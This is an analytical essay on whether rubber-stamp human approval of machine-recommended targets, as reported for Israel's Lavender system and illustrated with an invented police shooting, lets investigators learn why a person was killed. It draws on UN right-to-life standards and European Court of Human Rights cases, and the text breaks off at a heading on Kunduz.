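# Rubber-stamp human approval of machine-recommended targets and the investigation of killings

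## What must an investigation into a killing find out, and why is a human approver thought to help?

Several armed forces now use decision-support systems, software that analyses surveillance data and recommends people or places to attack. A person, called the approver, accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the rules forbid attacking a recommended target without the approver's consent. Armed forces point to this consent when they defend the systems. One argument for requiring it is that if an attack kills someone it should not have killed, investigators can ask the approver why.

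The argument is easiest to examine in a killing outside war, where the state's legal duties are strictest. In this invented case, a national police force is hunting a man who has threatened to bomb a railway station. Its software compares phone locations, number plates and camera footage, and at 7.40 one morning it flags a man walking towards the station with a rucksack. The duty officer in the control room sees a 91 per cent match and a recommendation to shoot. Nine seconds later she clicks "approve". A marksman at the entrance receives the order and shoots the man dead on the steps. The dead man was an electrician, and the rucksack held his tools. His sister writes to the police to ask why they killed him.

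The police can tell the sister that a trained officer authorised the shot, and they have the officer's staff number and the time to the second. She would still not know why anyone thought her brother was the bomber.

### The duty to investigate

International law gives her more than that. Under the right to life, a state must effectively investigate killings by its agents. The main modern statement of this duty is *General comment No. 36 (2019)* by the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 6 of that treaty forbids arbitrary killing. On the Committee's reading, the duty begins as soon as a state knows, or should have known, of a potentially unlawful death. The state should normally open a criminal investigation rather than leave the matter to internal discipline, and investigators should also examine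 the legal responsibility of superiors. In the electrician's case, the investigation would presumably cover whoever decided how strong a match must be before the software recommends a shooting.

The Committee wants such an inquiry to be independent, impartial, prompt, thorough, effective, credible and transparent. It also wants the inquiry to establish the truth about the events leading to the death, including "the reasons and legal basis for targeting certain individuals", and the procedures that state forces followed before, during and after the death. Investigators therefore have to find out why the person was targeted, as well as who fired or gave the order.

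An investigation must find out the reasons for a killing because its lawfulness depends on them. Police may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. A killing can comply with domestic law and still be arbitrary if it was unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate. An autopsy and a ballistics report can establish how the electrician died, but not what threat the duty officer believed she was facing or why she believed it. Her belief may matter even if it was false, since some courts apply an honest-belief test, which may excuse a mistaken use of lethal force if the belief behind it was sincere and held for good reasons. The Committee also expects states to plan police operations to minimise the risk to life, so an inquiry could ask why the police had so few checks between a software match and the use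 of a marksman.

*The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), is a more practical guide for investigators. It revises a 1991 manual that national, regional and international courts have used. The state must investigate even without a formal complaint, so the duty would apply even if the sister had not written her letter. Outside the fighting in a war, the duty covers every death that the state caused, whether or not anyone suspects that the killing was unlawful. A state that fails to investigate breaches the right to life, even if the shooting turns out to have been justified.

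Under OHCHR's Protocol, relatives have a right to learn the truth about the circumstances, events and causes of a killing. They and the wider public also have a right to information about serious violations in the state's records, including those held by the police, the military or security agencies. The Committee adds that the next of kin should be able to present new evidence and have legal standing in the investigation. The state should publish the findings, redacting only what is absolutely necessary to meet a compelling need. A police force whose explanation depends on confidential software may have strong grounds for redacting some technical details, but a published finding that amounts to "an authorised officer approved the shot" would leave out what the inquiry was supposed to establish.

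Investigability is the degree to which an inquiry can establish, after a killing, what happened, who did it, on what grounds, and whether it was lawful. A case can be strong on one of these and weak on another. The police know almost everything about what happened on the station steps and who did it, but they may know very little about the grounds.

### What changes in war

Most of what is known about machine-recommended targets comes from wars. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, draws on the group's research into four digital tools that Israel has used in Gaza. It also covers the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, in which US forces reportedly used the AI-enabled Maven Smart System to identify priority targets.

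The right to life still applies in such places, but different conduct violates it. The UN Human Rights Committee treats human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law that governs how parties to a conflict may fight) as complementary. Killing that complies with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary. A soldier may therefore attack an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at the time, which a police officer may not do. The legal questions are whether the person was a lawful target, whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive relative to the military advantage, and whether the attackers took feasible precautions.

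The trigger for an inquiry also changes. The rule that covers every death the state caused applies in peacetime and, during a conflict, to deaths outside the conduct of hostilities, such as the death of a prisoner. OHCHR's Protocol deals separately with deaths in the fighting itself. For armed conflict, the Committee requires states to investigate alleged or suspected violations. A death in an air strike does not by itself establish such a suspicion, and the force that carried out the strike often holds the facts that would raise one. The Committee partly addresses this by saying that states should, in general, disclose the legal basis for specific attacks, how they identify military targets, and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. It uses "should" for this disclosure and reserves "must" for the duty to investigate.

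Humanitarian law has its own loosely defined duty to investigate. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* explains that states must repress grave breaches of the laws of war and suppress other violations, but that those laws don't prescribe how. Each state decides how much evidence is enough to bring a charge. Investigators often start long after the event and without access to the relevant information.

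So an inquiry into a wartime killing has a weaker standard to meet and worse access to the facts. It also depends more on the identification of the target. In the station case, investigators could ask whether the electrician reached for something or ran. In war, the lawfulness of a strike can depend almost entirely on who the dead man was, since a fighter asleep in his bed may be a lawful target and his neighbour is not. Many targeting systems exist to make that identification. If the approver had no view of their own on who the man was, investigators have to start from the machine's classification and work backwards.

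### The argument for a human approver

The case for keeping a human in the decision developed in a debate about autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then a UN Special Rapporteur, raised the issue before the Human Rights Council in 2013. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* dealt with "lethal autonomous robotics", weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system, by contrast, only produces a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person consents.

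The two can share a good deal of machinery. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the point that targeting tools already in use rely on the same technology and processes that an autonomous weapon would need to identify and select targets. The difference is the approver, and for someone worried about investigations it looks like a large difference. The reasoning can be set out in four lines:

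1. Killings by the state must be open to investigation.
2. An investigation needs someone's reasons for the killing.
3. A human approver has reasons.
4. So a human must approve every killing.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its proponents put it more loosely and talk about responsibility more often than about reasons. Heyns gave two reasons why states perhaps ought not to deploy such weapons at all. One was that "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised" for them, and the other was that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies. He also held, in a passage of the same report quoted by Human Rights Watch, that "a human being somewhere has to take the decision to initiate lethal force" and thereby assume responsibility for each life lost. He placed that decision within a deliberative process and objected that handing it to a machine rules out deliberation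 where it is feasible.

He contrasted armed drones, where a person decides to use lethal force, with autonomous weapons, where nobody does. In a May 2013 statement, which Lawfare reproduced, he observed that drones still had a "human in the loop" who made that decision. A year later, in a report reprinted in the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he wrote that autonomous weapons had not yet been deployed.

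Heyns also made an argument from dignity, which he developed in a 2017 article. He argued that a person whom an algorithm selects for death becomes a string of digits, indistinguishable from anyone else in the weapon's range. This objection concerns how the decision is made and would still apply even if investigators could reconstruct every step of the killing, so it and the four lines above are independent of each other.

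Human Rights Watch bases accountability on the right to a remedy, which obliges states to prosecute grave violations and provide reparation. Its 2025 report argues that prosecutors would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator cannot understand, and that victims would face legal obstacles in suing programmers and developers. This would leave an "accountability gap". The report argues that people, unlike machines, can face and understand the consequences of what they do. It asks for "meaningful human control", which takes more than a click and includes an operator who understands how the system works and can intervene.

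Some arguments for human control do not depend on investigations. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) sets aside responsibility and defends the human freedom to show mercy by holding fire when the law would permit a killing. This differs from the four lines, which concern how a killing is explained afterwards. However, a person who approves everything does not exercise the freedom to hold fire either.

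The argument's first premise is close to a statement of existing law, with the looser wartime version noted above. The second is vague, because "someone" need not be the approver. The reasons for a killing may lie partly with a commander who set a threshold, or with engineers who chose the training data. Some of the evidence may also come from records rather than anyone's memory. Just Security points out that digital logs and auditable algorithms could help investigators reconstruct the moments before an attack, although users of many machine-learning systems can see only the inputs and outputs, not how the system got from one to the other. The conclusion therefore needs an extra assumption, that only an approver could supply the reasons. This depends on the technology and record-keeping, so it might be true of one system and false of another.

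People debating autonomous weapons had little cause to question the third premise. When the alternative is a machine with no approver, it is natural to assume that an approver would have reasons. That assumption is much easier to doubt with decision-support systems, because they always have an approver and the open question is what that person did before consenting.

### What the duty officer can give the inquiry

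The staff number in the log lets investigators identify the approver, whom they can summon, discipline or charge, and trace the chain of command upwards from her. The sister's lawyer would be much worse off without this. But investigators can't tell from a name whether the approver decided carefully, carelessly or not at all. Having the name may even do some harm if the authorities stop investigating once they have someone to blame.

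She can also testify about what happened. Suppose she tells the inquiry that the match was above 90 per cent, that her instructions were to approve anything above 90, and that four more alerts were waiting. Investigators would learn a lot about the threshold, the instructions and the workload, which would do much to meet the part of the Committee's standard that concerns procedures. They would learn nothing about the electrician except that he was next in the queue.

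Testimony can mislead even when nobody lies. Six weeks after a strike, having watched the footage several times, the approver might say that the man who was killed walked as if he were carrying something heavy. She may have thought so at the time, or she may have noticed it only afterwards, while trying to make sense of what she had done.

The inquiry most needs an examinable reason, meaning one that the approver held at the time and reached by their own assessment, and that investigators can recover and test against evidence. If the officer had opened two camera stills, compared the face with the suspect's photograph, and decided that the rucksack was the one in his video, investigators could check the system's records to confirm that she opened the stills. They could also look at the same images and judge whether a careful officer would have noticed that the ears were different. Even if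 the officer had been wrong on every point, the sister would still get an answer to her question. Bad reasons are also useful to an investigation, and are if anything what investigators are looking for.

A rubber-stamp approval is one given without an assessment that could have led to refusal. An Israeli intelligence officer reportedly used the phrase to describe his own part in approving targets from a system named Lavender. If the duty officer's click was a rubber stamp, the third premise is false in her case. Investigators can identify her and she can testify, but she never had a reason to think that this particular man was the bomber. They therefore can't recover her reason through a court order or patient interviewing, as they might if she were keeping it secret or had forgotten it.

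A defender of the argument could reply that she did have a reason, because the software recommended the shot and she trusted it. People often act on what others tell them. The marksman did so when he fired, and few would say he had no reason.

This is a fair point, but how far it goes depends on why she trusted the software. If she had studied tests of how often it misidentifies people in station crowds, investigators could obtain those tests and judge whether her confidence made sense. But the tests would give her a reason to approve recommendations in general, and that reason would have been the same for anyone the software flagged that morning. The Committee's standard concerns the targeting of "certain individuals". To learn why the software picked out the electrician, investigators would have to examine the system itself as well as the officer's reasons.

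An investigation may learn little from the system itself. Human Rights Watch's 2026 briefing warns that flaws in a system's inferences may be invisible "at the point of use and in subsequent reports", in which case investigators would be no more able to see them than the officer was. The briefing gives several reasons for this. A model may leave no trace of its reasoning that a human can read, and its users may have no information about the data that went into it. Officials may classify the details, or a company may keep them as trade secrets, and sometimes nobody wrote the relevant documentation. If the approver simply trusted the machine, the sister's question can only be answered by examining the part of the process that is hardest to investigate.

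None of this shows that rubber-stamping is common, and the nine seconds do not prove that it happened at the station. An officer who had been following the electrician on camera for twenty minutes might need only nine seconds to approve. People sometimes rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, and sometimes reject its advice even when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Critics of targeting software, Shany and Shereshevsky report, fear that automation bias leaves human control in place only nominally. Much may also depend on operational tempo, the rate at which a force proposes, approves and attacks targets, because a queue of alerts leaves less time to assess each one. Whether an approver had reasons is therefore a question of fact about each approval, and investigators cannot answer it from a log that records only a staff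 number and a time.

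## What is reported about the approval of Lavender's targets?

Much of what the public knows about how people approve a machine's targets comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who used a system named Lavender during the war in Gaza. They spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose article *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) appeared that April in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. The Israeli military denies much of what the officers said, while later reporting supports some of it and complicates the rest.

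### From a score to a strike

According to the officers, the army used to target only senior commanders for killing in their homes, and the procedure was slow. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, find out where he lived, and establish when he was there. The lists held a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided that it could target any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. This made tens of thousands of people potential targets, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

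The army used Lavender to find suspected militants. Lavender's developers gave it data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and it learned which traits they had in common. It then used mass surveillance data to compare almost everyone in Gaza with that pattern, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

People still had to decide what score was high enough to make someone a target. One of the six, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that this threshold changed. On days when the army was short of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior, and B. said that the total depended on the threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the targets included police officers and civil defence workers.

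About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it had identified the person's affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 per cent of cases. Because of this result, the army let officers adopt the system's lists wholesale. They no longer had to ask why the machine had picked someone, or look at the intelligence behind its choice. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, and B. said that it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

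Other software then tracked when the man came home. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a marked person entered his family's house, and the officer marked the house for bombing. The army set in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept for each junior target. Sometimes the target was not inside when the bombs fell, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

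Not all six officers vouch for every part of this account. Abraham attributes several steps only to "sources", which presumably means at least two officers, but he doesn't say how many.

| Claim | Support among the six officers |
|---|---|
| Almost everyone in Gaza received a score from 1 to 100 | "Sources", number not given |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four |
| A hand check of several hundred targets found 90 per cent accuracy | "Sources", number not given; B. also gives the accuracy figure |
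| Officers could adopt the lists without examining the intelligence | "Sources", number not given; B. agrees |
| The only check left was that the target was male | "Sources", number not given; B. describes doing it |
| The check took 20 seconds | One: B., about his own practice |
| The army lowered the threshold when targets ran short | One: B. |
| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Two, who gave different figures |

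This account relies on B. more than on anyone else, and he is the only witness for two of the steps. He told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". His description of the checks is therefore harder to dismiss as a complaint about the software.

The officers also disagree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly began adopting the lists automatically about two weeks into the war, and another source said everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking programs some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, most of the strikes on junior militants may have come before the army dropped the fuller checks. B. speaks of "thousands" of people killed, but nobody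 outside the military can say how many of them died after an approval like his. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked.

### What the 90 per cent measured

If the 10 per cent error rate is accurate, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The sample size is not the main worry, because if staff checked 300 targets, for example, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7 and 13 per cent.

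It is less clear what the staff who checked the sample counted as an error. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, whereas B. talks about membership of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a traffic policeman could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they would have recorded some civilians as correct identifications.

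The 90 per cent result also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so one would expect more of them to be civilians. The result therefore does not apply to the list on days when, according to B., the army lowered the threshold.

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. It's unclear whether the sample would have caught these mistakes, because staff who reviewed the evidence on the listed man could have correctly concluded that he belonged to Hamas even though somebody else was carrying his phone.

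Checking that the target was male would catch a phone that had passed to a wife, but not one that had passed to a brother. It would do little about the other errors the officers describe, such as marking policemen, civil defence workers, and men who shared a name and nickname with an operative. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people marked are marked by mistake, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check would remove the 20 women, leaving 80 mistakes among 980 people, or about 8 per cent.

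### Twenty seconds

B. said that he "would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and that he did dozens of these checks a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

B.'s phrase "at this stage" limits the 20 seconds to the check that the target was male. Permission to bomb also depended on a separate examination of the expected harm to civilians. By the officers' account, that examination was perfunctory too, at least in the first week, but B. did not claim that the whole decision to bomb took 20 seconds.

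The claim became broader with repetition. Abraham already writes in his own introduction that the officer spends 20 seconds on each target "before authorizing a bombing". *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up in +972 Magazine from the same month, attributes B.'s personal habit to "intelligence officers" in the plural, who sign off on individual strikes in that time. By November 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) treats it as common knowledge that targets were "approved in seconds".

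Checking all 37,000 people at B.'s pace would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. One officer working eight-hour shifts would need 26 days, and ten officers could finish within three. Sixty checks would have taken B. 20 minutes of the day. This is little time for an army at war, so it isn't obvious that the number of names forced anyone to work that fast. Another of Abraham's sources gave a different reason, that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. He was willing to accept the machine's margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it.

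### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 that it did not use artificial intelligence to incriminate targets, and it denied that a kill list of this kind existed. It said that its software consisted of "auxiliary tools" for officers, and that an analyst always had to examine a target independently and verify that it was legitimate.

The IDF gave the Guardian a longer response. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the version the newspaper printed, opens with a sentence that calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributes others to a flawed understanding of the IDF's directives and international law. The copy on the IDF's website lacks that sentence but is otherwise much the same. The IDF describes Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information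 on members of terrorist organisations up to date, and says it is not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also says that it has no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one, and that analysts must verify for themselves that a target meets the legal definition and the IDF's own restrictions.

The rest of the IDF's reply says that once a target is identified, its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for that target, never for a whole category. Commanders base this assessment on what they know before the strike, and the IDF objects to judging it by the results. The IDF says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its policy on this did not change during the war. It also says that unguided bombs are standard in developed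 militaries, that its aircraft can release them precisely, and that most of the munitions it used were guided. It accuses Hamas of placing its fighters and weapons among civilians. The IDF says that it investigates exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF (2024) published a fuller statement that June and last updated it on 19 October 2026. According to the statement, an intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF adds that appearing in Lavender is not enough on its own to make a person a target.

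The same statement covers the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, a related system that suggests buildings and other physical objects, whereas Lavender deals with people. The IDF says that an analyst must examine each suggestion thoroughly before it can become a target. It had earlier described the Gospel's role more broadly. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), from the second month after the war began, reports the military as saying that it uses artificial intelligence to select many of its targets in real time.

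Most of the IDF's reply describes what the rules require and forbid, while the officers described what people in the target rooms did and what their superiors allowed. Much of the reply could be true even if B.'s account is accurate, because a directive can stay in force while an order in a particular room permits a shortcut. The IDF gives no figures for how long an analyst's examination takes or how often analysts rejected people Lavender had flagged.

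The two sides contradict each other on whether the army had software that predicts who is a militant, and some of the evidence against the IDF comes from its own ranks. In 2023 a commander from Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, lectured at Tel Aviv University on a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the commander said, though he also stressed that people make the final decisions.

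### Later evidence

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Three of them said a person's Lavender score rose if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or were named in Hamas files.

Dwoskin's sources give more varied accounts of the checks than Abraham's do. Analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, which took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and two people told Dwoskin that the army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.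 Another person said that the army first "cut the work in half", which this person considered acceptable in a war, but "then they sometimes cut all the work". The same person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

A second news organisation therefore found a source for the male-only check, though the two organisations may have spoken to the same people. None of its sources repeats the 20-second figure, and the shortest vetting time that Dwoskin reports is three minutes. She also describes a check that B. doesn't mention. Soldiers obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people identified were still active members.

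According to Dwoskin, the target centre had about 300 soldiers, working around the clock. If they had divided the 37,000 names equally, each soldier would have needed about 41 hours to spend 20 minutes per name, and more than 600 hours to spend five hours per name. Many of the 300 had other work, including on the Gospel's recommendations, so the burden on the analysts would have been heavier. Still, the army probably had time to review every name briefly, but not at length.

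In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how American cadets treat machine advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the early reports, in which Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, were "likely incorrect". They cite Dwoskin's report as grounds for doubt. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted, in other words Israel's rules of engagement.

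The footnote is right about the exaggerated version of the claim, since Dwoskin's range of three minutes to five hours is inconsistent with a general practice of deciding on strikes in seconds. But her report, the only source the footnote cites, also describes the male-only check and attacks with no corroboration. The explanation about confidence levels is also consistent with B.'s account. The officers cited by Abraham say that the army sampled the list, accepted a 10 per cent error rate, and therefore stopped requiring officers to look further. If commanders had decided that 90 per cent accuracy was good enough, that would explain why B. needed only 20 seconds.

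Later testimony appears in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, which summarizes a report by Yaniv Kubovich in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz about three years after the war began. According to the summary, the army brought reservists with no intelligence background into its Targeting Directorate. One veteran said they looked for minor targets and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. He was describing choices made by people and did not mention Lavender, but those choices sound no more careful than the machine's. However, an investigator can at least find and look at a Facebook post.

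As of December 2026, no official finding on how officers approved Lavender's targets appears to have been published. Lawyers have assessed the system without one. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Any such conclusion about a particular strike depends on which account of the checks is true for that strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

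### What each account would mean for an inquiry

Suppose Lavender flags a man as a junior militant, an air strike kills him at home with his family, and an inquiry with full powers investigates why.

If the IDF's account is true of this strike, an analyst looked at intelligence beyond the Lavender entry and concluded that the man belonged to an armed group. Investigators could ask for that intelligence and judge whether it supported the conclusion. The IDF could rebut the allegation of rubber-stamping by showing a court the intelligence its analyst used. But the IDF does not mention a written record of the analyst's reasoning in any of its statements, so even a proper examination might have left little trace.

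The commander's approval may be a weaker check than it seems. Dwoskin reports that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same", a former senior official told her. Such a commander could weigh the expected harm to the neighbours, but would have trouble explaining why anyone thought the man was a militant. An analyst could at least open the information behind a prediction with a double click, and an inquiry might be able to find out whether anyone did.

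By B.'s account, the man's file might contain little more than a score and an approval. The grounds for treating him as a militant would be the traits that raised his score, the score threshold that day, the test on several hundred other people, and the order that allowed officers to rely on that test. Investigators would have to get all of these from someone other than B., and only the traits are specific to this man.

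If Dwoskin's account is right, investigators would also have to establish at the start which rules applied in that unit in that week, because a death might have followed five hours of analysis or none. Even if they reached a general verdict on Lavender, good or bad, they would still not know how much analysis had preceded a particular death.

The explanation from Kahn and her colleagues points to the commanders who accepted the confidence level. They presumably had the sample results when they made that decision, and investigators could ask whether a 10 per cent error rate was a defensible basis for bombing family homes. But like the duty officer's trust in her software, the decision is a reason for acting on the list as a whole, and it applies equally to the 90 per cent whom Lavender got right and the 10 per cent whom it got wrong.

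### What a check of sex could reveal about one death

Now suppose that B. made the check on this man, and that the army kept a perfect record of it, including the audio. From the check alone, investigators could learn:

- that the army had linked a particular voice to the name on the list
- that the officer judged the voice to be a man's, and whether he was right
- when he listened, and for how long

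They could not learn from this check whether the voice belonged to the man on the list or to a brother who had borrowed his phone. If it was the right man, they would not know whether he had ever fought for Hamas, had left years earlier, or worked as a policeman. They also would not know which of his contacts or habits had raised his score, whether he had cleared the usual threshold or only the lower one used on days when targets ran short, or who else was in the house.

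B.'s check could have led him to refuse a target, so it was not quite a rubber stamp in the strict sense. He would presumably have rejected the target if he had heard a woman's voice. But once he heard a man's voice, nothing else about the person's identity could have changed his answer, so he would have approved the militant, the militant's brother and the policeman alike.

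## What reasons does the law ask of someone who acted on another's identification?

B. approved targets that a machine had identified. Long before such machines existed, soldiers and police officers killed people whom their colleagues had identified, sometimes wrongly, and judges had to decide how much the person who fired needed to know for himself. Three judgments of the European Court of Human Rights are closely relevant to the approver's position. The Court decides whether states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights have broken it, and does not convict individuals. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life. Israel and the United States have not joined the Convention, so the judgments don't bind them, but the reasoning is still useful for thinking about an approver in either country.

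### Soldiers who believed a false briefing

In March 1988 the British authorities expected the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar on Tuesday the 8th. They sent soldiers from the SAS, an army special forces unit, to help the local police arrest the bombers. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), officials briefed the soldiers at midnight before Sunday the 6th. The officials expected three people to bring in a car bomb, carry weapons, and set the bomb off if anyone challenged them. The soldiers left convinced that the bomb would be a "button job", which a suspect could detonate by pressing a single button hidden in his clothes. Police officers at the briefing remembered hearing about timers as well.

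On the Sunday, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage entered Gibraltar, where Savage had parked a car. A soldier known as G looked at the car from the outside, thought its aerial was out of place, and reported a "suspect car bomb". He was not an expert in explosives or radio communications, and the Court thought his report meant little more than that a bomb could not be ruled out. By the time the report reached the four soldiers following the suspects, the bomb was described as definite. The soldiers shot all three suspects dead at close range, after hand movements that they took for attempts to detonate the bomb. None of the suspects had a gun or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car, although the authorities later found the suspects' explosives in Spain.

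The Court considered the soldiers separately from the operation. It accepted that they honestly believed, on the information they had, that they must shoot to prevent an explosion. Under the honest-belief test, a sincere belief held for good reasons at the time can justify lethal force even if it proves mistaken. Any stricter rule would put an unrealistic burden on people doing dangerous work. The soldiers had not inspected the car or weighed the intelligence themselves, and the Court did not expect them to. All nineteen judges agreed that the soldiers could rely on what their superiors had told them.

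By ten votes to nine, the Court found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life in how the authorities planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects cross the border despite having their photographs, knowing their aliases and having an arrest group nearby. They had also made too little allowance for being wrong. For example, the three might have come only to look around, since the ceremony was still two days away. Almost every key assumption at the briefing proved false, yet the authorities had presented these working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties, which made a killing "almost unavoidable".

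The soldiers' training made this worse, because once they opened fire they kept shooting until the suspect was dead. The Court therefore held that the authorities had to take "the greatest of care in evaluating the information" before passing it to the soldiers, who could not take that care themselves.

The nine dissenting judges thought that the majority had used hindsight. They reasoned that only the suspects knew what they were planning, and the authorities had to act on fragments of information. In their view, a decision is culpable only if the authorities should have chosen another course given what was known at the time. An inquest jury in Gibraltar had already found the killings lawful, without giving reasons. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, had voted eleven to six that there was no violation. McCann gives investigators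 a reason to examine the planners, but the Court decided against the planners by only one vote.

### How good the reasons must be

*McCann* left it unclear what counts as a good reason. An officer might sincerely believe something that no careful officer would have believed. The European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), about the death of Jean Charles de Menezes.

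On 22 July 2005 the London police were hunting four men whose bombs had failed to explode on trains and a bus the day before. Two weeks earlier, suicide bombers had killed 52 people on the same network. Surveillance officers watched a building where the police believed one of the four, Hussain Osman, was living. De Menezes, a Brazilian with no connection to the attacks, lived in another flat behind the same street door. He left for work at 9.33 and the officers followed him:

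- By 9.39, when he was on a bus, they described him as "a good possible likeness".
- By 9.46 they had changed this to "not identical".
- At 9.59 they received a request for the percentage likelihood that he was the suspect. They replied that they could not give one, but thought that it was him.
- At 10.03 he walked into Stockwell underground station.
- At 10.06 firearms officers followed him onto the platform, and two of them shot him dead in a train carriage.

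Two of the surveillance officers believed that the man they were following was not Osman, but nobody told the commander. He is listed as an unidentified male in every entry in the surveillance log, yet staff in the control room appear to have thought that the officers had identified him. The leader of the firearms team said he heard over the radio that "it was definitely our man". The commander then ordered the team to "stop" him, meaning that they should detain him. The firearms officers had heard that morning that they might have to confront a suicide bomber, and they understood the order differently. The Independent Police Complaints Commission, which investigated the shooting, estimated that the two who fired had at most five to ten seconds to decide.

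Prosecutors charged no individual officer. To convict the two who fired, they would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the men did not honestly believe they faced a lethal threat. English law allows self-defence even when that belief is mistaken and unreasonable, and treats the reasonableness of a belief only as a guide to whether the person really held it. De Menezes's cousin, Patricia Armani Da Silva, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this test had prevented the authorities from properly examining whether the killing was justified.

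The Court rejected her complaint by thirteen votes to four. It held that judges must assess "good reasons" from the position of the person who used force, with the knowledge and time that person had, rather than as detached observers. It also held that reasonableness is not a separate condition, though it would have difficulty accepting a belief as honest if the person had no reasons that made sense even from their own position. The Court added that it had never found a violation because a belief it accepted as honest rested on poor reasons.

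Three of the dissenting judges, Karakaş, Wojtyczek and Dedov, read McCann as requiring both an honest belief and objective grounds that justified the mistake. They warned that under the majority's approach, officers who killed through gross negligence might escape criminal liability. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had intervened in the case, wanted officers to make reasonable attempts to find out the facts before using lethal force.

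The two officers' honest belief that de Menezes was a bomber explains very little about why he died, because the explanation for that belief lies with other people. An inquest jury later found that contributing factors included poor photographs of Osman, the surveillance officers' views not reaching the commander accurately, and the failure to stop de Menezes before he reached public transport. The complaints commission needed nearly 890 witness statements to reconstruct the morning. Prosecutors still described "an almost complete absence of any worthwhile contemporaneous records" as perhaps the most significant problem in understanding what had happened.

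### What the colonel at Kunduz knew

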